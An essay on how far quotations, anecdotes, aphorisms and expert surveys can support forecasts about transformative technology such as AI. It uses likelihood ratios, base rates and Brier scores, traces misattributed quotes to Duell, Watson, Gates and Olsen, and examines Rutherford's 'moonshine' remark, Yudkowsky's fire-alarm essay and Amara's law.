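# Whether quotations and anecdotes can support forecasts about transformative technology

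## What it means for something to support a forecast

People who argue about a transformative technology (one whose spread changes an economy or society on the scale of steam power or electricity) usually have little direct evidence of how it will turn out. So they cite famous sayings, expert estimates, old predictions that failed, or things they saw at work. Probability theory has a fairly simple account of when such material counts as evidence and how much it should change a forecast.

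People often cite a failed prediction about AI to argue that current ones will fail too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) quotes the line and adds that he was wrong, though perhaps only about the timing. The quotation is genuine and the prediction did fail, but to judge whether this supports a forecast about current predictions, we would also need to know which current prediction is supposed to fail, how often predictions like Simon's fail, whether the people predicting now resemble him in the ways that matter, and whether anyone would still repeat the line if it had come true.

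### Turning a claim into a forecast

Evidence can support a claim only if the claim has definite content. A forecast is a claim about the future that gives, or can be made to give, an outcome, a date and a probability. Simon's 1965 sentence at least has a date. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he had said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". That sentence sets no date, so the prediction can never be late. *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, recounts the prediction and reads a horizon of about ten years into the lecture as a whole.

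Careful modern writing also often makes claims that are too vague to score as forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously". That may be excellent advice, but a reader who puts the chance at 5% can agree with it, and so can one who puts it at 60%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, has a test for whether a question is clear enough to forecast. A clairvoyant should be able to answer it just by looking into the future. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines for question writers, cites his example of a question that fails, "Will the US decline as a world power?" Narrower questions can fail too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" could be settled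 by a press release, a testing permit or the robotaxi company's first paying passenger, and that these come months apart.

The forecast "machines will soon do any job" needs more precise wording. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on an older survey that asked experts about machines that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and the survey's designers later wished they had defined "most". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) used tighter wording in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for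 tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The two questions look nearly identical, but their answers are 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. In the newest round of the survey, with answers from December 2024, the gap is 56 years (2042 against 2098), according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The form of the answer also mattered in 2023. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Someone who says "AI researchers expect machines to do any job by such-and-such a date" without giving the wording could therefore pick dates decades apart.

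A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, a stated test for judging it true or false. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a fully specified example. The outcome is that, by 2100, a commercially available system beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It counts as having happened if more than half of the institute's panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave this outcome an 80% probability and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

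The panel vote makes the question answerable, but it also means that people are forecasting what a panel will say. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute report that presented the panel, originally turned answers to another such question into plain probabilities. After readers objected, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid progress" scenario, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

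### How much a piece of evidence supports a forecast

Once the claim is definite, support has a plain meaning. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if learning the evidence should raise your degree of belief in it, as Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, sets out. The size of the support is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. (Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* uses the other common name, Bayes factor.) A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for this claim, however impressive it sounds. To use the ratio, state your belief as odds and multiply:

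odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) applies this rule to forensic witnesses, and the same rule applies to experts on technology. Suppose you give a technology a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. You pick an expert before you know her view, and she says the technology is close. Suppose also that such experts say "close" 60% of the time when the technology does arrive within ten years, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

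Suppose the technology arrives in 20 of 100 such situations, and the expert says "close" in 12 of those 20 and in 32 of the other 80. She says "close" 44 times in total, and the technology arrives in 12 of those cases, or 27%. She says "not close" in the remaining 56, and it arrives in 8 of them, or about 14%. Anyone who would raise their forecast after hearing "close" must therefore be prepared to lower it after hearing "not close".

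The shift of seven percentage points, which may look small for an expert's word, depends on the 60 and the 40, and both numbers are invented. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (Lund and Iyer, 2024), by two statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a juror who hears a fingerprint examiner declare a match. The juror assumes that the examiner has some skill but has no idea how much, and her likelihood ratio comes out at 4. Then she sees test results from comparisons where the truth was known. Examiners declared a match in 61.4% of the pairs that came from the same finger and in 0.147% of the pairs that didn't. Her ratio rises to 358, although the examiner has said nothing new and sounds no surer than before.

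I find another of Lund and Iyer's examples hard to forget because of how it changes the surface meaning of words.

A statement's value as evidence depends on how often people make it when a claim is true compared with when it is false. In one large test, firearms examiners comparing cartridge cases answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons where the cases came from the same gun, and in 735 of 2,180 where they came from different guns. An "inconclusive" answer therefore favours different guns by about 33 to 1. An enthusiast who has called a technology close every year for thirty years would say so whether or not it was close, so his statement has a ratio of 1, whatever his qualifications.

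A second expert who reaches the same view independently multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, which raises the probability to 36%. If her view comes only from reading the first expert's article, the probability stays at 27%. Ordinary listeners seem to reason in a roughly Bayesian way. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) modelled how an expert's knowledge and trustworthiness should affect an argument, and found that people's ratings of such arguments broadly fitted the model. But forecasts about new technology have no table of results like the examiners', so the listener has to guess the two percentages.

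### Rates, selection and scores

The 20% in the example would usually come from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of comparable cases. If 4 of 20 technologies at a similar stage arrived within ten years, the base rate is 20%.

The example also specified that you picked the expert before you knew her view. Without that condition, you get a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases are chosen depends on how they turned out. Suppose an advocate searches ten independent experts for one who will say "close". With the same 60% and 40% chances, he finds at least one 99.99% of the time if the technology is coming and 99.4% of the time if it isn't. The ratio falls to about 1.006, so his quotation raises your forecast only from 20% to 20.1%.

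Surveys show how easy it is to find an expert to quote for opposing views. In a poll of 103 AI researchers that Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it. A writer could therefore quote any of about 23 published researchers for the first view, or about 4 for the second. A writer can also favor one view by choosing which group to cite. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff may know more, but people who already expected more from AI may also have been more likely to choose to work there.

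Forecasts can be scored once their outcomes are known. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they called 70% likely will happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A baseline forecast comes from a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and skill means scoring better than the baseline.

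Brier (1950), a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, where he scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19. He counted the gaps for rain and for no rain separately, so the modern figure is half that, 0.095. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21 on the modern scale, much worse than the real forecasts. But in a longer series of 85 forecasts, the forecasters were poorly calibrated. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

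### Five things people cite

With these terms in hand, it is easier to see what separates the things people bring to an argument about technology.

A quotation shows that someone said something. Its weight as evidence depends on who said it, what they based it on, and how it reached you. Simon's sentence was an expert's judgement when he wrote it in 1965, but someone who reads it sixty years later in an article about failed predictions is seeing a quotation that was chosen because the prediction failed.

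An aphorism is a short, memorable generalization, such as "New technology always takes longer than its makers say", usually given without its scope or evidence. People are equally likely to repeat this one whether or not the technology at hand is late, so hearing it again has a likelihood ratio of 1. It can still be useful if someone counts how often it holds, because the resulting base rate can support a forecast regardless of how the saying is worded.

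Anecdotes report one case or one person's experience and aren't collected by a sampling rule. If a programmer says that an AI system did a week's work in an afternoon, you have good reason to think that this can happen, but you can't tell from that account how often it does. The answer also varies with the group you ask. NDTV's article also reports that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say it lets them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less. Among Anthropic staff, the share is 59%.

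Expert judgement is a trained person's estimate. It can draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, and if it includes a number and a date, it can at least be checked. But knowing a technology and forecasting it are different skills. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape AI's path.

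A track record is the full set of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes. Unlike a list of successes, it includes the misses, so a listener can replace the guessed 60% and 40% with measured figures. Tournament organisers use such records to identify superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions. Telling forecasters apart reliably takes around 100 questions, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in one of those tournaments.

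### Why the long range is hard for all of them

Transformative technologies are rare almost by definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to place AI on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching electricity's level by 2040, and another 35% of going beyond it. If these labels are even roughly right, there are only a handful of comparable cases. With five cases, changing your mind about one moves the base rate by 20 percentage points. An aphorism about such technologies is based on the same five cases, and an anecdote about AI describes an early version of it, while the forecast is about later versions.

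The other problem is that feedback on long-range forecasts comes late. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. The same experts' median date for general AI is 2050, so feedback on that forecast will take much longer. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, is scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199.

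Experts who forecast the distant future rarely learn whether they were right, so their track records build up slowly. A forecaster who starts at thirty and makes ten twenty-year forecasts a year will see her hundredth result at about sixty. By then, her early results will show how well she understood the field decades earlier, and it may have changed greatly since. Famous quotations are often old enough to check against what happened, but those tend to be about older technologies.

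Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a partial way round the delay in checking forecasts against outcomes. They suggest scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements, as well as on accuracy. Scores for predicting judgements can arrive in weeks, but a forecaster could score well on them even if the whole group is wrong about the technology.

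## Famous wrong predictions as evidence

Old predictions have one advantage over new ones: we know how they turned out. People who expect a technology to arrive soon often use this against experts who doubt it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eminent experts said that some technology was impossible or a long way off.
2. The technology arrived soon afterwards.
3. So today's expert doubts deserve little weight.

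The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

Even if the first two steps are true, the third follows only if the experts in the stories were typical of experts who doubt. People who use the argument rarely state this assumption, let alone check it. In several of the best-known stories, an earlier step is also doubtful, because there is no good evidence that the expert said the words.

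### Four sayings and where they came from

*Who said that?*, a slide from the computing association USENIX, lists five embarrassing quotations, one about talking films and four about inventions and computers. Nobody has found a record of any of those four from the year the slide gives for it.

The oldest of these predictions, "Everything that can be invented has been invented", is attributed to Charles Duell, the US commissioner of patents, in 1899. Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, saw the line in a company's advertisements in 1985 and asked the company for its source. *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989) recounts that the company referred him to two books. *The Experts Speak* (1984) cited *The Book of Facts and Fallacies* (1981), which gave no source. Sass then read Duell's report for 1899, in which Duell showed patents growing from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899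 and asked Congress to help improve the patent system.

The sentence attributed to Duell comes from a joke. Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* reprints it from the 1899 almanack of the humour magazine *Punch*, where a publisher's office boy says it to a visiting genius. The story of the despairing patent official is older. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found it in an 1883 journal, which described an unnamed examiner who had resigned some forty years earlier to paint portraits because he thought human inventiveness had reached its limit. Later tellers dated the resignation to 1833, 1883 or 1836, and a 1976 newspaper column moved the story to 1899, when Duell held the office. The attribution to Duell is therefore false, and rather unfair, because in 1902 he said that the new century's advances would make all earlier ones "appear totally insignificant".

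Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*, found no printed version earlier than 1981. In *Our Daily Bleg*, he reports IBM's explanation that people garbled something Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in April 1953, which was that IBM had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to some 20 firms, expecting five orders, and had received 18. IBM is an interested party, but its account would explain the number five. If it is right, IBM did underestimate demand by a factor of more than three, but only for one machine and about 20 possible customers. *Three digital computers* (JJJRLandau, 2008) suggests a British parallel from a 1969 lecture, in which Lord Bowden recalled, nearly two decades later, consulting the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree after joining the manufacturer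 Ferranti in 1950.

It is less clear whether Bill Gates said "640K ought to be enough for anybody", a line about the memory limit of early IBM personal computers that people usually date to 1981. O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, traces the attribution to January 1990. *Did Bill Gates say 640K ought to be enough for everyone*, a page from a question-and-answer site, cites a similar remark from 1985, when the magazine *InfoWorld* quoted Gates, without a source, as saying "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". Gates denies the famous line, and says in ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008) that no one involved in computers would ever call a certain amount of memory enough for all time. Shapiro calls the line "undoubtedly apocryphal", which seems too strong given the 1985 version; "unproven" is fairer. Gates did say on record in 1989 that in 1981 he felt he was providing enough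 room for ten years.

Ken Olsen, who ran the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly told a convention in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, found that this version rests solely on the memory of David Ahl, who had wanted DEC to sell a personal computer. Ahl supplied the line for *The Experts Speak* in 1982. In another retelling, in 1984, he recalled Olsen making the remark at a company meeting about Ahl's plan.

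Olsen said in his defence that he had computers at home himself, and that he had objected to the idea of a computer that ran the whole household, down to recording what you took from the refrigerator at night. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this and treats the quotation as a sensible remark taken out of context. That may well be right, though one of Olsen's explanations dates from 2000, when the personal computer had already succeeded and he had good reason to prefer the kinder reading. O'Toole also found a less famous remark, which he had seen only in a search-engine snippet and had not verified. In 1983 *Business Week* apparently quoted Olsen as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users want to share files. If that quotation is genuine, it is much better evidence of an expert's error than the famous one, because it is a dated, reasoned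 prediction about his own industry that turned out to be wrong.

Three of the four sayings also depend on the same two books. The 1981 book printed Duell's line without a source and is the earliest known source for Watson's. The 1984 book copied Duell's line from the 1981 book and added Olsen's. Repeating these lines in an advertisement, a slide and an article therefore adds no independent evidence, although someone who sees all three may feel that it does.

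Some wrong predictions are genuine, so nobody needs doubtful quotations to show that forecasters make mistakes. In 2006 David Pogue wrote in *The New York Times* that Apple would "probably never" make a phone. He later admitted the mistake in *Scientific American* and explained his reasoning. He had correctly assumed that Apple would never let phone carriers control its software, but he hadn't considered that a carrier might give up that control, as Cingular did.

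### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, may have made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

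Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, explains the experiments behind Ernest Rutherford's 1933 remarks on atomic energy. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used a particle accelerator at Rutherford's laboratory to fire protons at lithium. When a proton hit a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei and released a lot of energy. But hardly any protons hit a nucleus, and accelerating all of them took far more energy than the few successful collisions released. Rutherford was therefore right to call the process, as *The Times* reported, "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

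The surviving versions of Rutherford's remark differ in scope. In the short notice in *Nature*, such expectations are simply "the merest moonshine". But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to fission, quotes a version that limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". The limited version describes 1933 correctly, while the one in *Nature* sounds like a prediction for all time.

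Rutherford lacked a way to make the reactions sustain themselves. According to the usual story, retold in MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, the physicist Leo Szilard read the *Times* report, was annoyed by it, and thought of the answer while crossing a London street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If an element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could release four, the four could release eight, and after eighty rounds there would be more than a trillion trillion. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, so the poor efficiency of the proton beam would no longer matter. As Europhysics News (2011) notes, Rutherford's statement is true of a single reaction, but not of a chain reaction.

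But Szilard didn't know of any such element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't report the experiments that revealed uranium fission until 1938, and no reactor generated electricity until 1951. Whether atomic power arrived "soon" after Rutherford's remark therefore depends on the resolution criterion. If we read him as saying "not within ten years", he was right about bombs and electricity, and wrong only about the experimental reactor of 1942.

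In a 2011 paper, as Backreaction summarises it, the historian John Jenkin argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release nuclear energy, and deliberately played the prospect down to delay a terrible weapon for as long as he could. Some of what Badash and colleagues report fits this. In 1916, during the war, Rutherford said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. But he also wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that if atomic disintegration were feasible it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly. It is harder to see why he would keep up a pretence in a private letter, though the letter seems to predate the discovery of the neutron, and he could have changed his mind by 1933. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's "moonshine" remark was not an error, and it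 would not be evidence of what he believed, because he would have said it whether or not he thought atomic energy was coming.

Rutherford was also only one of many prominent scientists who spoke about atomic energy. Badash and colleagues found eminent scientists on both sides of the question in the four decades before fission. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, said around 1915 that the energy was there but that people did "not yet" know how to release it. Francis Aston told the British Association in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. Others expected practical uses much too soon. The chemist Henry Bolton wondered in 1900 whether little discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and newspapers greeted the Cockcroft–Walton experiment with talk of the "complete abolition of irksome manual labour".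 Someone choosing quotations from this period could find a far-sighted prophet or a foolish enthusiast as easily as a foolish sceptic.

### When the doubter is the builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses two cases that are harder to dismiss because in each the doubter went on to build the technology he had doubted. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalls that one of these doubters, Wilbur Wright, told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew.

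Yudkowsky gives no source for this story. It comes from Wilbur, who told it after the brothers had succeeded. Some caution is warranted, because he may have enjoyed recalling his gloomiest day once he had done what he thought impossible, and he may have had hopeful days that he never mentioned. But there is no particular reason to think he made it up, and nobody in 1901 was much better placed to judge.

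The other case is Enrico Fermi. In 1939, Yudkowsky writes, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was in charge when a pile of uranium bricks in Chicago did just that. Fermi's forecast is the only one in this collection with a probability attached, and the probability makes it oddly hard to call wrong. Its Brier score is 0.81, which is terrible, but even a well-calibrated forecaster gets that score on one in ten of their 90% forecasts, so it can't show whether Fermi was overconfident or unlucky. We would need his other 90% forecasts. (Yudkowsky also believes that a year later Fermi put net power from fission fifty years off, but admits that he didn't keep the citation.)

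### Ten errors out of how many?

Suppose a list quotes ten eminent experts who each dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, and every quotation is genuine. How often, then, are experts wrong when they dismiss something?

A list of ten mistaken dismissals by experts doesn't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out how many dismissals they made in all. If they made 20, they were wrong half the time, and a forecaster should put the chance that the next expert who says "not soon" is wrong at 50%. If they made 1,000, that chance should be 1%.

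The list does little even to distinguish a high error rate from a low one. Suppose a writer wants ten failed dismissals and has 1,000 dismissals to search through. If half of them failed, he is certain to find ten. If only 2% failed, there will be about 20, and his chance of finding at least ten is still above 99%. The likelihood ratio between "experts are wrong half the time" and "experts are wrong one time in fifty" is therefore barely above 1. The list rules out only the claim that experts are never, or almost never, wrong.

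The 990 correct dismissals are missing because nobody has a reason to remember them. A physicist who said every year from 1903 onwards that there would be no atomic bomb within ten years would have been right 32 times in a row, through 1934, and then wrong ten times in a row. Only the last ten statements would interest someone compiling a book of expert blunders. Rutherford repeatedly expressed doubts of this kind. In 1914 he told the US National Academy of Sciences that the atomic bombs in a recent novel by H. G. Wells did "not at present seem at all promising". That was good advice for anyone planning the next ten years, but it is far less famous than his "moonshine" remark.

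To find out how often dismissals are wrong, someone would have to collect them by a rule that ignores how they turned out, then count the wrong ones. People arguing about long-range forecasts seldom do this, and the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has said that their arguments are mostly anecdotal.

### The opposite list

Failed dismissals need to be weighed against failed promises. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast of "within twenty years" had failed by 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, so it has the same problem as Olsen's, but people still use it to mock AI researchers and Olsen's to mock sceptics. When Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* came out in 2017, a reader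 in a thread of the same name on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had the "exact opposite problem" from flight, since it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

A list of failed promises and a list of failed dismissals can both be accurate, even for a single technology. If a technology takes fifty years to arrive, enthusiasts have decades to promise it too early, and sceptics can still doubt it in the last few years before it arrives. In atomic energy, Bolton's promise of radium lamps came a generation before Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine. But using such lists to decide whom to ignore proves too much, because a reader who ignored today's doubters over ten failed dismissals would also have to ignore today's enthusiasts over ten failed promises, and would have no experts left to listen to.

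### What Yudkowsky's argument supports

Yudkowsky's essay is the best defence of citing these cases, largely because he claims less than most people who cite them. He says that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists close to the work, and gives reasons to expect this. He doesn't say that experts who doubt are usually wrong.

One reason these predictions fail is that "fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do it", and an expert can feel that way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Another is that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most experts know only what is average for their field. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. Yudkowsky interprets Rutherford's remark this way, suggesting that because physicists in 1933 had to split atoms by laboriously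 bombarding them, talk of free energy may have sounded like an insult to their effort.

The history of fission gives this some support beyond single quotations. Badash and colleagues conclude that even in 1939, after the discovery, nuclear physicists generally thought the applications were too distant to examine carefully and assumed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. This was six years before Hiroshima. The finding covers only one technology, but it describes a whole profession, and the historians weren't collecting mistaken predictions.

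Yudkowsky also describes a conference where most of a panel of AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores then stood at 50 to 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. The story is weak evidence about experts in general because it is an anecdote from someone with a strong view on the subject. But his question to the panel is a good one because answering it turns a vague "far off" into a forecast that somebody can check.

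The logic is clearer in a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay than in any of the historical cases. A player rolls a 20-sided die until she gets a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. If she says "probably not in the next two" before each roll, she is perfectly calibrated and will be right about 90% of the time. Yet in every game, she will have said it immediately before the 1 appears. So if breakthroughs arrive a bit like this, even flawless forecasters will have said "not soon" just before each one.

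It is easy to confuse the share of breakthroughs that experts dismissed with the share of dismissals that proved wrong. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 dismissals failed. If there were only 12 real breakthroughs in that period, experts would have dismissed ten of the 12 shortly beforehand, and Yudkowsky would be right that breakthroughs usually take experts by surprise. Yet 99% of the dismissals would still have been correct. His claim is about what experts said before breakthroughs that did arrive, so his cases don't show what happens after experts express doubt, which is what the popular argument depends on.

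Famous wrong predictions can still change a forecast, and we can estimate roughly how much. Suppose you again start from a 20% chance of arrival within ten years, but this time a leading expert says "not soon". If you believe such experts say this only 5% of the time when the technology is coming, and 95% of the time when it isn't, her doubt should cut your forecast to about 1%. If you then learn about Wright and Fermi and decide that experts in their position miss an approaching breakthrough, say, 60% of the time, the same doubt should cut your forecast only to about 14%. If you conclude that experts say "not soon" equally often in both cases, your forecast should stay at 20%.

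The percentages are invented, but the limit doesn't depend on them. Showing that an expert's doubt is uninformative can only bring you back to the forecast you had before she spoke. To go above 20%, you would need experts to be *more* likely to say "not soon" when a technology is coming than when it isn't, and nothing in these cases suggests that. A single genuine case is enough to refute the claim "if it were close, the leading people would know", but even many such cases can't establish when a technology will arrive.

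Yudkowsky accepts this himself. He writes that a prediction of "fifty years" is no sign that something is about to happen, since people were also saying it sixty years ago. He thinks confident predictions about timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, which counts equally against being sure that a technology will arrive in five years and being sure that it won't. He concludes that if experts can't be relied on to notice when artificial general intelligence is close, people who would want to prepare for it should start before experts agree that it is. That advice can be sound at 14% but would be much harder to justify at 1%, and the 14% still depends on the 20% you started with.

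## Aphorisms about technology and how to test them

We can't learn how often experts are mistaken from a story about one expert's mistake. Aphorisms seem to fill that gap because they are general. According to Amara's law, probably the best known, people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. If this were reliably true, you could improve on anyone's forecast about AI by lowering it for the next few years and raising it for the decades after that.

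The law is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The date of his sentence is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* gives it as 1978. For *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the writer Matt Ridley asked Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo said that Amara had put the idea into words long before they met, and guessed that the first written version was in a report from the 1960s or 1970s.

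The idea is older than 1978. In 1965 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten, and he already called this a "modern maxim". Bill Gates gave the periods as two years and ten in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations. People have evidently found the idea convincing for at least sixty years, though a saying can feel true for reasons largely unrelated to how often it is right.

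### What Amara's law leaves open

Licklider and Gates gave numbers, but Amara's famous version has none, and people who supply their own don't agree. Ridley thinks we expect too much over the first ten years and too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. So if someone forecasts the effect of a new technology ten years from now, Licklider's and Gates's versions imply the forecast is too low, while Ridley's implies it is too high. A reader who wants to correct the forecast can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

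The aphorisms also differ in what people are supposed to misjudge. Licklider wrote about what people can do, Gates about what will happen, and Amara about a technology's effect. People can underestimate one of these while overestimating another. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a year-end figure for AI's ability at software tasks, and a new model nearly reached it before the survey closed, which looks like a short-run underestimate. But an AI system can become more capable in a few months while most companies carry on as before, so a defender of Amara could reply that the *effect* is still smaller than people expected.

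The result of a test also depends on who counts as "we." On atomic energy, Henry Bolton's prediction of radium bicycle lamps would count as an overestimate, and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" would count as an underestimate.

A less obvious ambiguity is whether the law concerns one forecast or two. It could mean that a forecast made today will be too high about the next few years and too low about the next few decades. It could also mean that people are too hopeful when a technology is new and too gloomy later, once it has disappointed them. Ridley moves between these readings. He cites the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. That seven-year forecast was much too low, so if the law is about single forecasts, it counts against Ridley's version. Ridley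 counts it in favour, as the kind of remark people make after the early hype subsides. But the hype had not subsided in 1998, two years before the dot-com crash.

Ridley's example of early hype has the opposite problem. When scientists released the draft human genome in 2000, Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Ridley treats this as an overestimate because genomics had produced little useful medicine ten years later. But Clinton was talking about his listeners' grandchildren, many of whom are not yet adults.

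With this much freedom, almost any outcome fits the rule. If a technology disappoints for ten years, that was the short run. If it still disappoints after thirty, the long run hasn't arrived yet. If it takes off immediately, people underestimated it, and we can count the years from some earlier invention. Ridley points out that neural networks have existed in rudimentary form since the 1960s, so AI's short run may have ended long ago or may be happening now. Because the rule fits success and failure equally well, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

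Ridley uses the law to make one dated forecast. He expects a rash of reports within ten years that self-driving cars have fallen short and that there are more jobs for drivers than ever. Ten years after that, he expects such pessimism to look foolish. This is easier to test, and somebody could count the drivers. But a "rash of reports" is a very low bar, because journalists could probably have produced one in any year since the first self-driving car.

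### Reasons to think it might be true

Some decent arguments for Amara's law don't depend on loose wording. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a 2026 column for computer engineers, argues that people make both errors because those who design a technology think about the technology and not about the economy it has to enter.

In the short run, designers overlook obstacles to adoption. A product that works well in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and resistance from people who like their routines. MP3 compression made music files small enough to send over the internet, but at first there were no suitable licences or payment systems for selling music that way, and record companies and file-sharers ended up in court. In the long run, designers overlook how changes accumulate as thousands of firms try things, copy what works and build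 products that depend on one another. Two decades after the file-sharing service Napster, streaming had changed how people make, sell and find music.

Early hype may also help cause the later success. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a Free exchange column in *The Economist* from August 2024, describes how Victorian investors lost money when railway shares crashed, and the companies then used the capital they had raised to lay track across Britain. Dot-com investors paid for fibre-optic cables in much the same way.

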